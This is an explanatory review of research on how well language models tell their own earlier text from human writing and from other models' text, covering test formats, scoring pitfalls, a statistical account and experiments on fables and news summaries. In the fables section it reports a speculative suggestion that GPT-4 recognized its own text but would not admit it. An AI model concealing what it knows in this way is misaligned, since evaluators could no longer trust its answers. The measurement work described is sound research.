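# How well language models tell their own text from human writing and from other models' text

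## The task, the terms and the scores

Language models are far better at telling their own earlier text from human writing than from the writing of other language models. Many score well above chance when the other text is human, but the same models often do little better than chance when it comes from another model.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that all three models it tested had the least trouble telling their own summaries from others when the other summary was written by a person. A related gap persists in the strongest models of late 2026, which are much better at detecting machine-written text than at naming the model that wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single text and no list of possible authors. Google's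 Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 97% of the wholly machine-written texts and one of 9,687 English texts by people. The best score for naming the exact model behind a machine-written text was 10.7%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 and two other models named the developer correctly for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study asked models who wrote a text, never whether they had written it themselves, so its figures show how much a strong model can infer about a text's author, and a different test is needed to show whether a model can recognize its own writing.

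### Language models and their training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy is H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), in nats if the logarithm is natural. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token has an entropy close to 0. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69, and an even split among ten gives 2.30. Low entropy means the model is confident in its prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong.

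The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the token that actually comes next more probable. People wrote most of that text, but the machine-written share is growing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that machines wrote 31% of quality-filtered web text from August 2026. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text in the same form, whether that is a recipe or a quarrel. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model in pretraining is never exposed to the consequences of its own output. It predicts text that already exists, and nothing rewards it for distinguishing its own words from anyone else's.

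Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The stages vary between models. OLMo 3, an open model that G. and Lindsey examined stage by stage, went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example replies), then preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse replies), and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Post-training usually trains only the assistant's side of a conversation, so the model gets far more practice at playing the assistant than any other character.

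A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and usually much of their data and training, such as Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. Desai and colleagues define families more narrowly and treat Claude Opus as its own family. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer can distill its own large model into a smaller one, or train a model on the outputs of a rival's. The new model can acquire the older one's style along with its skills, which makes their families harder to tell apart if the two models come from different ones.

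### Text without a memory of writing it

"Own text" here means text that the same model generated earlier and now sees again with no record of having written it. The model lacks this record because its weights do not change when people use it, and a new conversation normally starts with no trace of earlier ones. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test suite covering 15 cognitive functions, similarly defines self-recognition as recognizing one's own traces "without contextual memory". To recognize its own text, the model can use only the text itself and whatever training left in its weights about how it writes.

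Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in an empirical sense, to mean that the same underlying model produces the text and judges it. They don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) list the same instance, the same family and AI in general as possible meanings of "self", but the five earlier studies they review all use it to mean the same model.

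Even that choice leaves some odd cases, because an instruction can change the writing without changing the model. In an experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, wrote news summaries in the character of a librarian, a pirate and others. The same model, no longer playing a character, then gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's, although it had written both. Such figures are claim rates, meaning the share of texts from a given source that a model labels as its own, or the probability it puts on that answer.

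### Three ways to ask

In a pair test, the model sees two texts and picks the one it wrote. The prompt might read: "Here are two summaries of the same article. You wrote one of them in another conversation. Which one? Answer 1 or 2." In a single-text test, the model sees one text and says whether it wrote it: "Here is a short essay on city parks. Did you write it? Answer yes or no." In a candidate-list test, the model sees one text and picks its writer from a list of names: "One of the ten models listed here wrote this letter. Which one?"

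Results depend on the test format and on where the text appears in the prompt. St. Amand and colleagues ran pair tests and single-text tests on many of the same models and found a higher median accuracy in pairs, along with a wider spread. They attribute the higher median to the fact that a model shown two texts has about twice as much to read and can compare them. Rankings also differed between the formats, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first in pairs and eighth on single texts. Most experimenters quote the text inside the user's message. When St. Amand and colleagues instead inserted it as though the model had just said it, median accuracy fell.

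A model asked which of two texts is its own may also answer an easier question instead, such as which text is better. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick out their own answer from a set written by different models, and the models tended to pick whichever answer seemed best, regardless of which model wrote it.

When shown a pair of texts, many models favor whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. If the model's own text always came first, a model that answered "1" every time would score 100% without recognizing its own writing. Experimenters therefore show each pair twice, with the texts swapped, so that a model that always picks the same position gets one answer right and one wrong. This bias is strong in some models. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 switched to the other text in 25% of cases,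 GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

Averaging a model's confidence over both orders of a pair can show that it recognizes its own text even when it is biased toward one position. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to "1" when its own text comes first and 0.7 to "1" when its own text comes second. It answers "1" both times, so counting correct answers gives it 50%. Its confidence in its own text was 0.9 and then 0.3, which averages 0.6. Panickssery and colleagues average confidence in this way. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) counts answers, so 60% in one paper is not quite equivalent to 60% in the other.

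### What a guesser scores

Random guessing scores 50% in a pair test. With a list of ten names, if each of the ten wrote an equal share of the texts, random guessing and giving the same name every time both score 10%.

Single-text results are harder to interpret. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, collected 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models, and asked every model whether it had written texts drawn from the whole pool. Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would reach 90% accuracy.

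Two rates help to separate knowledge from habit. The hit rate, h, is the share of its own texts that a model claims. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of other authors' texts that it claims. If a fraction q of the texts are the model's own, then

accuracy = q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − f).

When q is 0.1, other authors' texts make up nine-tenths of the score, so a model can score very well by denying that it wrote any of the texts. The table shows this for some hypothetical models. Its "equal-weight accuracy" gives half the weight to a model's own texts and half to other authors' texts.

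| Behavior | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, one text in ten its own | Equal-weight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Claims most of its own texts and few others | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Claims very little, but mostly its own | 20% | 2% | 90% | 59% |

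If a tenth of the texts in a test are a model's own, a model that claims 80% of its own texts and 20% of the others has an ordinary accuracy of 80%. A model that always answers "no" gets 90%, even though only the first model can tell the texts apart. For this reason, St. Amand and colleagues give equal weight to accuracy on a model's own texts and accuracy on other texts. The score is ½ + (h − f)/2, where h is the share of its own texts that the model claims and f is the share of other texts it claims. It is 50% whenever the two shares are equal.

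Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of claims that are correct. F1 has the opposite weakness to accuracy, because a model can raise its score by claiming texts indiscriminately. In their set-up, a model that claimed all 1,000 texts would get an F1 of 18%, against about 10% for one that claimed a random tenth of them. The DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok models almost never claimed a text, which kept their accuracy high. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, claimed nearly half of the texts, which gave it one of the better F1 scores.

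A false-alarm rate also depends on who wrote the other text. In tests by G., Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct assigned a probability of about 0.85 to having written its own one-sentence summaries and close to zero to having written human ones, over some 30 summaries of each kind. But it was about as confident that it had written a base model's summaries as its own. A test that used only human text for comparison would have missed these false alarms.

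Some single-text scores avoid the problem of a bias toward "yes" or "no" by comparing two separate answers. Ackerman and Panickssery count a model as right if it puts more probability on "yes" after its own text than after the other author's. Guessing again scores 50%. However, a model can pass while answering "no" to every text. For example, a probability of 0.04 on "yes" for its own text and 0.01 for a person's counts as correct. GPT-4 behaved much like this in tests by Panickssery and colleagues, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered "yes" to most texts. Comparing probabilities can detect a faint signal that the yes-or-no answers don't show, but it is a poor guide to how the model would answer a user who asked.

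### Three abilities behind one answer

A model can know that a text is machine-made, that it wrote the text, or what its own name is, without knowing the other two.

A model can recognize machine-made text by the shared assistant style, the features that post-trained models have in common and human writers mostly lack. This is enough to pass a human comparison, where the other author is a person, if the model takes itself to be an AI and picks the text that reads like an AI's. In a model comparison, where the other author is another language model, both texts read like an AI's, so the same rule scores 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery draw this distinction between "true" self-recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own writing style, and the ability to tell more human-like text from less human-like text.

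Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small assistant model, could tell its text from human text, but its base model could not. Familiarity with human prose can't fully explain this, because the base model has it too. They infer that the assistant learned from its own outputs during post-training. But post-training also teaches a model what assistants in general sound like, and a comparison with human text can't show which of the two explains the result.

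A model can distinguish its own text from other models' text only if its text has a model-specific signature, meaning features that separate it from every other model's text, and the model can use those features. An outside classifier might easily detect a signature that the model itself can't use.

Earlier studies disagree partly because they did not all test for the same ability. In St. Amand and colleagues' comparison of designs, the two papers that reported self-recognition most clearly, by Panickssery and colleagues and by Ackerman and Panickssery, included human text among the alternatives. The papers by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues used only other models' text as alternatives and found no consistent self-recognition.

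An identity claim is a model's answer when someone asks for its name or maker. A developer can teach that answer directly without changing how the model writes. Bai and colleagues asked each of their ten models "Who are you?" ten times. GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half its answers. The other nine named their own family every time, but this did little to help them recognize their own text.

Candidate-list tests mix the two abilities, because the model has to identify the text's author and also know which name on the list is its own. In one reasoning trace that Bai and colleagues collected, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as not real on the grounds that it had not come out yet. A wrong answer given for that reason is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 can recognize its own prose. Pair tests and single-text tests avoid this problem because they refer to the model only as "you".

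## Why another model's text is the harder comparison: a statistical account

If language models share a strong assistant style and each has only a small signature of its own, that would explain why models have more trouble telling their own text from another model's than from human writing. Experiments can also test more specific predictions that follow from this explanation.

### What cancels when both authors are models

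Many features of a text can be measured, such as sentence length, punctuation and how openly a story states its moral. If H is the average of these measurements for human text, a is the shift that assistant models share, and sᵢ is the further shift peculiar to model i, then model i's text averages H + a + sᵢ. On average, it differs from human text by a + sᵢ and from model j's text by sᵢ − sⱼ. The shared shift a cancels out when two models are compared, however large it is.

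Suppose a model labels every machine-made text as its own, but no human text. If half the texts in a single-text test are its own and people wrote the rest, it makes no mistakes. In pairs against another model, it would label both texts as its own, so it has to guess and scores 50% on average. If ten models each wrote a tenth of the single texts, as in the test by Bai and colleagues, it labels all of them as its own and its accuracy is 10%. A mixed pool can give a misleadingly high score. If the texts by others are half human and half machine-made, this model gets an equal-weight accuracy of 75% without detecting anything specific to its own style.

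In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a writing prompt from each of 10,272 short stories by people and had five models write stories from the same prompts. They described every story by its narrative choices, such as how often it jumps in time, and left style out. Using only these features, a classifier scored 93.2% at telling human stories from machine-made ones and 68.4% at identifying which of the six sources wrote a story. (Both figures are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers.) The second task is harder even by chance, since a random guess would be right about one time in six, so 68.4% is evidence of a real signature. Still, the models' stories were similar to one another and quite different from the human ones. For instance, models in general tended to spell out their themes, while only GPT tended to use gossip as a plot device.

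How small a model's signature is depends on which feature of the text is measured. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' answers to the same open-ended prompts. Its similarity score is 1 if answers from two models differ no more than two answers from one model, and 0 if they differ as much as answers picked at random across all prompts and models. The score was 0.91 for overall meaning, 0.34 for one measure of overlap in wording, and only about 0.1 for the way answers open and close. The models said similar things in different words, so a model trying to tell its own text from another model's will get little help from content but could get a good deal from openings and closings.

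Outside classifiers can learn to use such differences. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that separated five model families with 99.7% accuracy, and with 84% accuracy on texts from model versions it had not trained on. The texts therefore differ even when a model fails to pick out its own.

### A score for each text

Davidson and colleagues give a simple formula for converting the size of a difference into a test score. They treat a model as though it rated each text and picked the one with the highest rating. The rating of its own text comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean X and standard deviation 1. The ratings of the other texts come from normal distributions with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. X is the average advantage of the model's own text, and at X = 0 the model is guessing.

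In a pair test, the gap between the two scores has a mean of X and a variance of 2, because the two variances add up. The model is right when the gap is positive, which happens with probability

pair accuracy = Φ(X/√2),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. With n texts, the model's own has to beat all n − 1 others, and the probability is

accuracy among n = ∫ φ(z − X) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

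where φ is the height of the bell curve. The values of X below are illustrative. X = 2 could stand for a human comparison and X = 0.3 for a model comparison.

| Head start X | Two texts | Five texts | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 28% | 15% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% | 67% |

The same small head start gives 58% in one test and 15% in another, so results from different formats can look contradictory when they aren't. A small head start is also easy to miss. With 100 pairs, the standard error for random guessing is five percentage points, so 58% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

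The formula also helps to compare classifiers. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers that identified which of eight models, each from a different family, had written a text 81% of the time. On the formula's assumptions, that is equivalent to about 95% accuracy when choosing between two models. The same kind of classifier was only 61% to 72% accurate at telling two Llama models apart. The signature is a difference between two particular models, and it is smaller when they are closely related. A model should therefore most often mistake its close relatives' texts for its own.

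Position bias can hide a small head start. Davidson and colleagues represent this bias as a bonus, β, for whichever text is in the position the model favors. If β = 3 and the head start, X, is 0.3, the model picks its own text 99% of the time when that text is in the favored position and 3% of the time when it isn't, for an average of 51%. Raising X to 2 increases the average to only 62%.

### Where the assumptions fail

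The formula for more than two texts assumes that the scores are independent, meaning that one text's score can't be used to predict another's and doesn't depend on which other texts the model sees. This assumption fails when the other texts resemble each other. Suppose the nine other texts in a list of ten come from near-copies of one model, and their scores rise and fall together. Then a model that scores its own text above one of them scores it above all of them, so it picks its own text from the list of ten 58% of the time, just as it does in pairs. Independence also fails if the model scores a text differently depending on the texts shown with it, as it might score a plain text shown beside an ornate one.

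Davidson and colleagues checked whether models kept their preferences between two answers when a third was added. Among the clear cases, 985 preferences held and 18 reversed. Scoring each answer independently would produce this stability, but so would many other ways of choosing. When the team converted scores from tests with three and five answers into pair scores, the figures agreed closely for many models but not for Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 or Mixtral 8x22B.

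The assumption that every rival's score centers on 0 is a more serious problem. If models choose the text they consider best, as Davidson and colleagues concluded, a strong rival's score will center on some value μ above 0. Pair accuracy becomes Φ((X − μ)/√2), and with X = 0.3 and μ = 0.5 it falls to 44%. X then measures how strongly a model prefers its own text for any reason, including quality. St. Amand and colleagues also found that models tend to claim the better text as their own, and call this a dominant confound.

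Having both models judge the same pairs can separate their shared taste from any extra credit each gives its own text. Suppose models A and B agree that A writes better, by an amount q, and each also adds s to the score of its own text. A's accuracy is Φ((s + q)/√2) and B's is Φ((s − q)/√2). If s is 0, B loses as much accuracy as A gains from its better writing, so their accuracies average exactly 50%. If s is 0.3 and q is 0.5, A scores 71% and B 44%, an average of 58%. So a model that scores below 50% can still have some ability to recognize its own text, and one that scores well above 50% may have none. In Davidson and colleagues' data, Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's about 30% of the time, an average of 59%. Shared taste can't produce that average, but it could arise if each model simply likes its own way of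 writing, which the test can't distinguish from recognition.

### Knowing which side is one's own

Seeing that two texts differ is not enough, because the model also has to know which one is its own. Say that it notices a telling difference in a fraction d of pairs and then assigns it to the right author with probability k. If it guesses in the remaining pairs, its accuracy is

½(1 − d) + d × k.

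When k is ½, accuracy is 50% even if the model detects a difference every time. When k is below ½, detecting differences more often lowers accuracy.

In a human comparison, k is high because a model only has to know that it is an AI and pick the AI-like text. In a model comparison, it needs more specific knowledge, such as whether it is the one that puts spaces around its dashes. Bai and colleagues recorded a case where this kind of knowledge was wrong. GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude based on the pattern "not merely X but Y", but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" the most of the models tested.

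An outside classifier avoids the problem because its training texts are labeled by author. A language model has much less to learn from, particularly about itself. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written a text, it named the exact model for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. This suggests that knowledge of how a model writes comes largely from public text by or about that model. Hardly anyone can have published text under a new model's name before its developer gathered the pretraining data, so whatever the model knows about its own signature has to come mostly from post-training.

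If a model fails because it doesn't know which side is its own, some practice with labeled examples should raise its accuracy even though the texts stay the same. St. Amand and colleagues found that such training did improve recognition, and that the improvement could carry over to test formats not used in training.

### "I wrote it" against "someone else did"

The best possible answer to "Did you write this?" weighs two probabilities. One is the probability of the text if the model wrote it, and the other is its probability if someone else did. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule shows how to use it:

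odds that the model wrote it = odds before reading × P(text | I wrote it) / P(text | someone else did).

A language model can in principle estimate the top of this fraction, since it computes the probability of each token. But the top alone is a poor guide to whether the model wrote the text. A famous speech is highly predictable to a model that has memorized it, yet the model did not write it. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct disclaimed such texts even though its entropy on them was very low. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that people's news summaries tended to be more predictable to the small model Ministral-3-8B-Instruct than its own. If it had claimed whichever summary was more predictable, it would usually have claimed the human one.

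To calculate the bottom of the fraction, the judging model needs a usable estimate of how the other author writes. Suppose a rival model wrote a text whose natural log probability is −105 under the judging model's own habits, −150 under a typical person's and −100 under the rival's. If the alternative author is a person, the text favors "I wrote it" by 45, which is overwhelming. If the alternative is the rival, the text counts against "I wrote it" by 5, or odds of about 148 to 1. A model that always assumes the other author is a person will claim every machine-made text that is closer to its own habits than to a person's, and so behave much like the model that claims them all.

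Every model learns a great deal about human writing in pretraining, but its knowledge of other models' writing is patchier. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named the right developer for nearly all texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers. Distillation may explain part of the drop. But when the judges credited an open model's text to Claude, their explanations usually mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits. Desai and colleagues conclude that the judges did not recognize the author and guessed a familiar name.

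The classifier that Ko and colleagues built learns a separate model of how each family writes. It compares the text's probability under each one, token by token, with a cap so that no single odd word can decide the result. When the language model versions changed, the classifier's models of the families became less accurate and it made more mistakes, but it could still tell machine-made text from human text almost perfectly. This is what one would expect if the families share a large and stable style while their individual signatures change from version to version. A chatbot asked about its own writing has no such set of models and must come up with an alternative author itself. G. suggests that a model playing a character uses its default assistant persona as that alternative.

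The likelihood ratio also leads to two predictions about test design. First, a weak signature can affect a model's choices in pair tests without affecting its yes-or-no answers. Suppose the model is 1.6 times as likely as another writer to produce a given text. If only one text in ten is the model's own, the odds before reading are 1 to 9, and reading the text raises the probability that the model wrote it from 10% to only about 15%. A perfectly rational model would answer "no" to that text and every text like it. In a pair test, one of the two texts is the model's own, so the odds start even and the same weak evidence is enough to decide the choice.

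Second, longer texts should help, because the evidence from each token adds up. If each token favors the true author by 0.005 on average, 100 tokens give a total of 0.5, or odds of 1.6 to 1, and 1,000 tokens give 5, or 148 to 1. This holds only if the model represents both authors accurately. If it is wrong about the other author, more text can make it more confident in the wrong answer.

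## Experiments that compare human text and other models' text side by side

If the assistant style that models share doesn't help them tell their texts apart, a model should recognize its own text more easily beside a person's than beside another model's, even when the rest of the test stays the same. Comparing results from separate papers can't test this, because the tasks, prompts and scoring differ too. A few teams have run both comparisons on the same models with the same kind of text. Most of this work dates from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The scores describe those older models, but the reasons behind them may still apply to newer ones.

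### Fables by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2

In an early hackathon project, *Turing Mirror*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues (2023) took 189 short fables written by people, each with a moral, and had three models write a new fable for every moral. The same models then judged pairs of fables, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the share of correct answers after correcting for position bias.

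| Model | Own fable or a person's | Own fable or another model's | A person's fable or another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 81% | 35% |
| Claude 2 | 63% | 54% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | near chance | 35% | 28% |

All three models were better at recognizing their own fable when the alternative was written by a person rather than another model. But GPT-3.5's results fit poorly with the idea that models tell their own text from human text by spotting the assistant style. A model that could spot that style in general should be good at telling a person's fable from another model's, and GPT-3.5 got this wrong about two times in three. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the newer models imitated people better, so GPT-3.5's fables stood out from both theirs and people's. If so, GPT-3.5's writing was unusually distinctive for its time, which would explain why it also did well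 at telling its own fables from other models'.

GPT-4 scored 35% over 756 judgments, which is too low to be bad luck. Its answers depended on who had written the fables, but they usually pointed to the wrong author. It may have noticed a difference and misidentified which fable was its own, or it may have preferred the other models' fables. The team also suggested, as a very speculative possibility, that GPT-4 recognized its text and would not admit it. GPT-4 did worst when the prompt mentioned AI, and the prompt for the human comparison didn't. This also weakens the comparison between the columns, because both the wording and the author changed.

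### News summaries by Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Panickssery and colleagues gave a model a news article and two summaries of it, one of which the model had written. They used the same prompt whoever had written the other summary. They told the model that it had written some summaries and that others had written the rest, without saying who the others were. The articles came from XSUM, which pairs BBC stories with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs stories with three or four short highlights. To stop formatting from giving the author away, the team removed bullet points and opening phrases such as "Here are some highlights" from the models' summaries.

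GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time across all the alternatives. It had done far worse than GPT-3.5 on fables, so which model did better depended on the task. GPT-4's errors came mostly from position bias. On CNN/DailyMail, it chose the same summary in both orders for 62% of the pairs, and 96% of those choices were correct. On XSUM, the figures were 69% and 78%. The smallest Llama 2 model picked the same position for every CNN/DailyMail pair, so its average confidence of 0.505 in its own text reflects tiny shifts in probability that never changed an answer. GPT-3.5's average confidence was 0.535 on XSUM and 0.481 on CNN/DailyMail. The paper has no significance tests, so such small departures from 0.5 deserve little weight.

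These averages combine results that varied with the other author. Llama 2 could tell its own summaries from people's but not at all from GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although GPT-3.5 came from the same developer. This surprised Panickssery and colleagues, who had expected a model to recognize its own text more easily when the other author was less similar to it.

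The two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, each had trouble telling their own summaries from those of models that wrote better ones, which is what would happen if they were picking the better summary. Twenty hired readers preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and they preferred GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time.

The models' preferences could also explain some of their success at telling their own summaries from human ones. They generally rated human summaries lower than machine-written ones. Many of the human summaries in CNN/DailyMail are clipped newsroom lines, such as one about a driver who "just has cut on face", and an assistant model rarely writes like that. A model that chose the summary with complete sentences would pass this comparison without considering who wrote either one. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries even more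 strongly than it recognized them, with an average confidence on CNN/DailyMail of 0.91 for preference and 0.75 for recognition.

### One summary at a time

Panickssery and colleagues also showed each model one summary at a time and asked whether the model had written it. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to "yes".

| Model asked | Llama 2's text | GPT-3.5's text | GPT-4's text | Human text |
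|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.726 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.860 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4 | 0.195 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.013 |

GPT-3.5's results are close to those expected from a model that recognized only the shared assistant style and leaned heavily toward "yes". Its probability of claiming a summary as its own was nearly the same for all three models' summaries, though slightly higher for GPT-4's than for its own. For human summaries, the probability was about 0.11 lower than for its own. If these probabilities are treated as the shares of summaries it claimed, its accuracy, with both sources weighted equally, is 55% at telling its own summaries from human ones and just under 50% at telling them from GPT-4's.

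When shown one text at a time, Llama 2 labeled texts as its own at the same rate regardless of source, even when humans wrote them. It had shown some ability to reject human summaries when they were presented in pairs, but that ability disappeared with single texts. The shared style therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can tell its own text from human text, because the model must still associate that style with itself.

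GPT-4 almost always answered that it had not written the text it was shown. Because models differed so much in how often they answered this way, Panickssery and colleagues used a relative score to compare them. They gave a model two summaries of the same article, one its own, and measured its confidence that it had written each. The score is its confidence for its own summary divided by the sum of the two confidences, so 0.5 means that the model was equally confident about both. They added Claude 2 as another author for this test.

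| Author of the other summary | GPT-4, XSUM | GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | GPT-3.5, XSUM | GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.581 | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 | 0.638 | 0.619 | 0.514 | 0.502 |
| Claude 2 | 0.561 | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.498 |
| The other GPT model | 0.526 | 0.602 | 0.500 | 0.493 |

For both GPT models, human summaries were the easiest to tell from their own on both collections. GPT-4 also scored above 0.5 against every other model, so it had some ability beyond telling machine text from human text, though a preference for better summaries could have contributed to those scores too.

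GPT-4's claim rate for Llama 2's summaries seems to conflict with its article-by-article scores. GPT-4 seems to have put a probability of 0.195 on having written Llama 2's summaries and only 0.039 on having written its own, yet it favored its own in the article-by-article scores. Both results can be true if GPT-4 was very confident that it had written a minority of Llama 2's summaries and rejected the rest. A misprint could also explain the conflict. Either way, the 0.195 figure is poor evidence that GPT-4 mistook Llama 2's writing for its own.

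### Training on labeled pairs

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on labeled pairs from 500 articles to see whether this would improve recognition. They then tested the models on other articles.

After training, GPT-3.5's average confidence in its own text rose from 0.48 to 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.54 to 0.90 on XSUM. According to the paper's summary, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored above 90% after training, but the trained Llama 2's scores in the detailed tables are no higher than 0.80.

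GPT-3.5's improvement can't have come only from easy comparisons with human text. If a third of the test pairs contained a human summary and GPT-3.5 had become perfect on those, it would still have needed an average of about 0.94 on the model comparisons to reach 0.96 overall. So GPT-3.5's summaries differed from GPT-4's and Llama 2's in ways that GPT-3.5 could learn to use but had not used before training. On XSUM, two training examples raised the score to 0.63, and ten raised it to 0.67. Two examples can hardly teach a model how four authors write, so they may have helped mainly by showing GPT-3.5 which of two visibly different kinds of summary was its own. On CNN/DailyMail, however, two examples made almost no difference.

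GPT-3.5 may have learned something quite crude. As a control, the team trained other copies of GPT-3.5 on unrelated tasks, one of which was to pick the longer of two summaries. The copy trained this way on CNN/DailyMail scored 0.17 when asked which summary it had written, apparently because it kept picking the longer one, which was usually somebody else's. If so, always picking the shorter summary would have scored about 0.83 on these pairs. Length was much less useful on XSUM, where the length-trained copy scored 0.57, so the 0.90 there must rest on something else.

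GPT-3.5's learned ability carried over to new material. It scored 0.76 on XSUM after training on CNN/DailyMail, and 0.74 in the reverse direction. In single-text tests on CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.81 against Claude 2, which was absent from its training pairs, 0.89 against people, and 0.72 against GPT-4 and Llama 2. Human text was still the easiest to reject after the model had been trained on which texts were its own, as one would expect if the differences between models are smaller, as well as less familiar, than those between models and people.

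### Texts of equal length

Length also mattered in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments with Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small assistant model. They used the same two news collections and added two other datasets, DOLLY and SAD. DOLLY contains people's answers to instructions about Wikipedia passages, such as requests for a summary. From SAD, the Situational Awareness Dataset, they took the openings of human texts from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act, and had the model continue them. They paired the model's own texts with alternatives that included the human originals and texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, two Llama 2 models and Llama 3's own base model.

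In the first round of pair tests, Llama3-8b-Instruct could tell its own text from human text on all four datasets, and from other models' text on all but SAD. The researchers had not expected so small a model to do this well. Its news summaries were typically one and a half times as long as the human ones, and often longer than other models' summaries. Its choices tended to correlate with length. On both news datasets, length predicted its choices better when the other text was by GPT-3.5, Claude 2 or Llama 2 than when it was by a person.

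Ackerman and Panickssery therefore cut all the texts to the same number of characters, trimming both texts in every pair so that the model never compared a text that broke off with a complete one. The model then largely or entirely lost its ability to tell its own text from other assistants' text. It could still reject the base model's text, which sometimes degenerated into nonsense, and human text, though in most datasets it rejected human text less often than before. The results were much the same when they selected texts that were already equal in length.

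This is some of the clearest evidence that a shared assistant style affects self-recognition. Without length as a cue, little distinguished the model's text from other assistants' text, though much still distinguished it from human writing. Ackerman and Panickssery similarly suggest that post-training is alike enough across developers to make assistants' texts easy to tell from human ones and hard to tell from one another.

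Trimming may have removed a relevant cue, since length is part of how a model writes and recognizing its own typical length is a form of self-knowledge. The base model's choices also depended on length, but it attributed the longer text to someone else when that text was usually its own. Only the assistant correctly treated greater length as a sign of its own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore suggest that the assistant's use of length may have reflected real knowledge of its own output.

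The results on DOLLY suggest that this knowledge was shallow. People's answers there were longer than Llama 3's, but the model still treated the longer text as its own. Trimming the texts raised its score against people because it removed this misleading cue. Picking the longer text works when the other author is a journalist who has to fit three lines, but fails when the other author writes at length.

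The summaries in the trimmed tests were also under 100 tokens long, and a weak signature provides little evidence in so short a text. A model that fails on trimmed summaries might therefore still be able to pick out its own essay.

### What post-training added

The single-text tests compared Llama3-8b-Instruct and its base model directly. The table gives both models' scores against human text, with guessing at 50%.

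| Dataset | Assistant model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| DOLLY | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The assistant's scores on CNN/DailyMail, XSUM and SAD are statistically distinguishable from guessing, but its 52.3% on DOLLY is not. Even its best score, 65.8%, corresponds to a head start of only about 0.6 on the bell-curve formula from the previous section. Telling its own text from human text can be hard for a small model even when the task is easy in principle.

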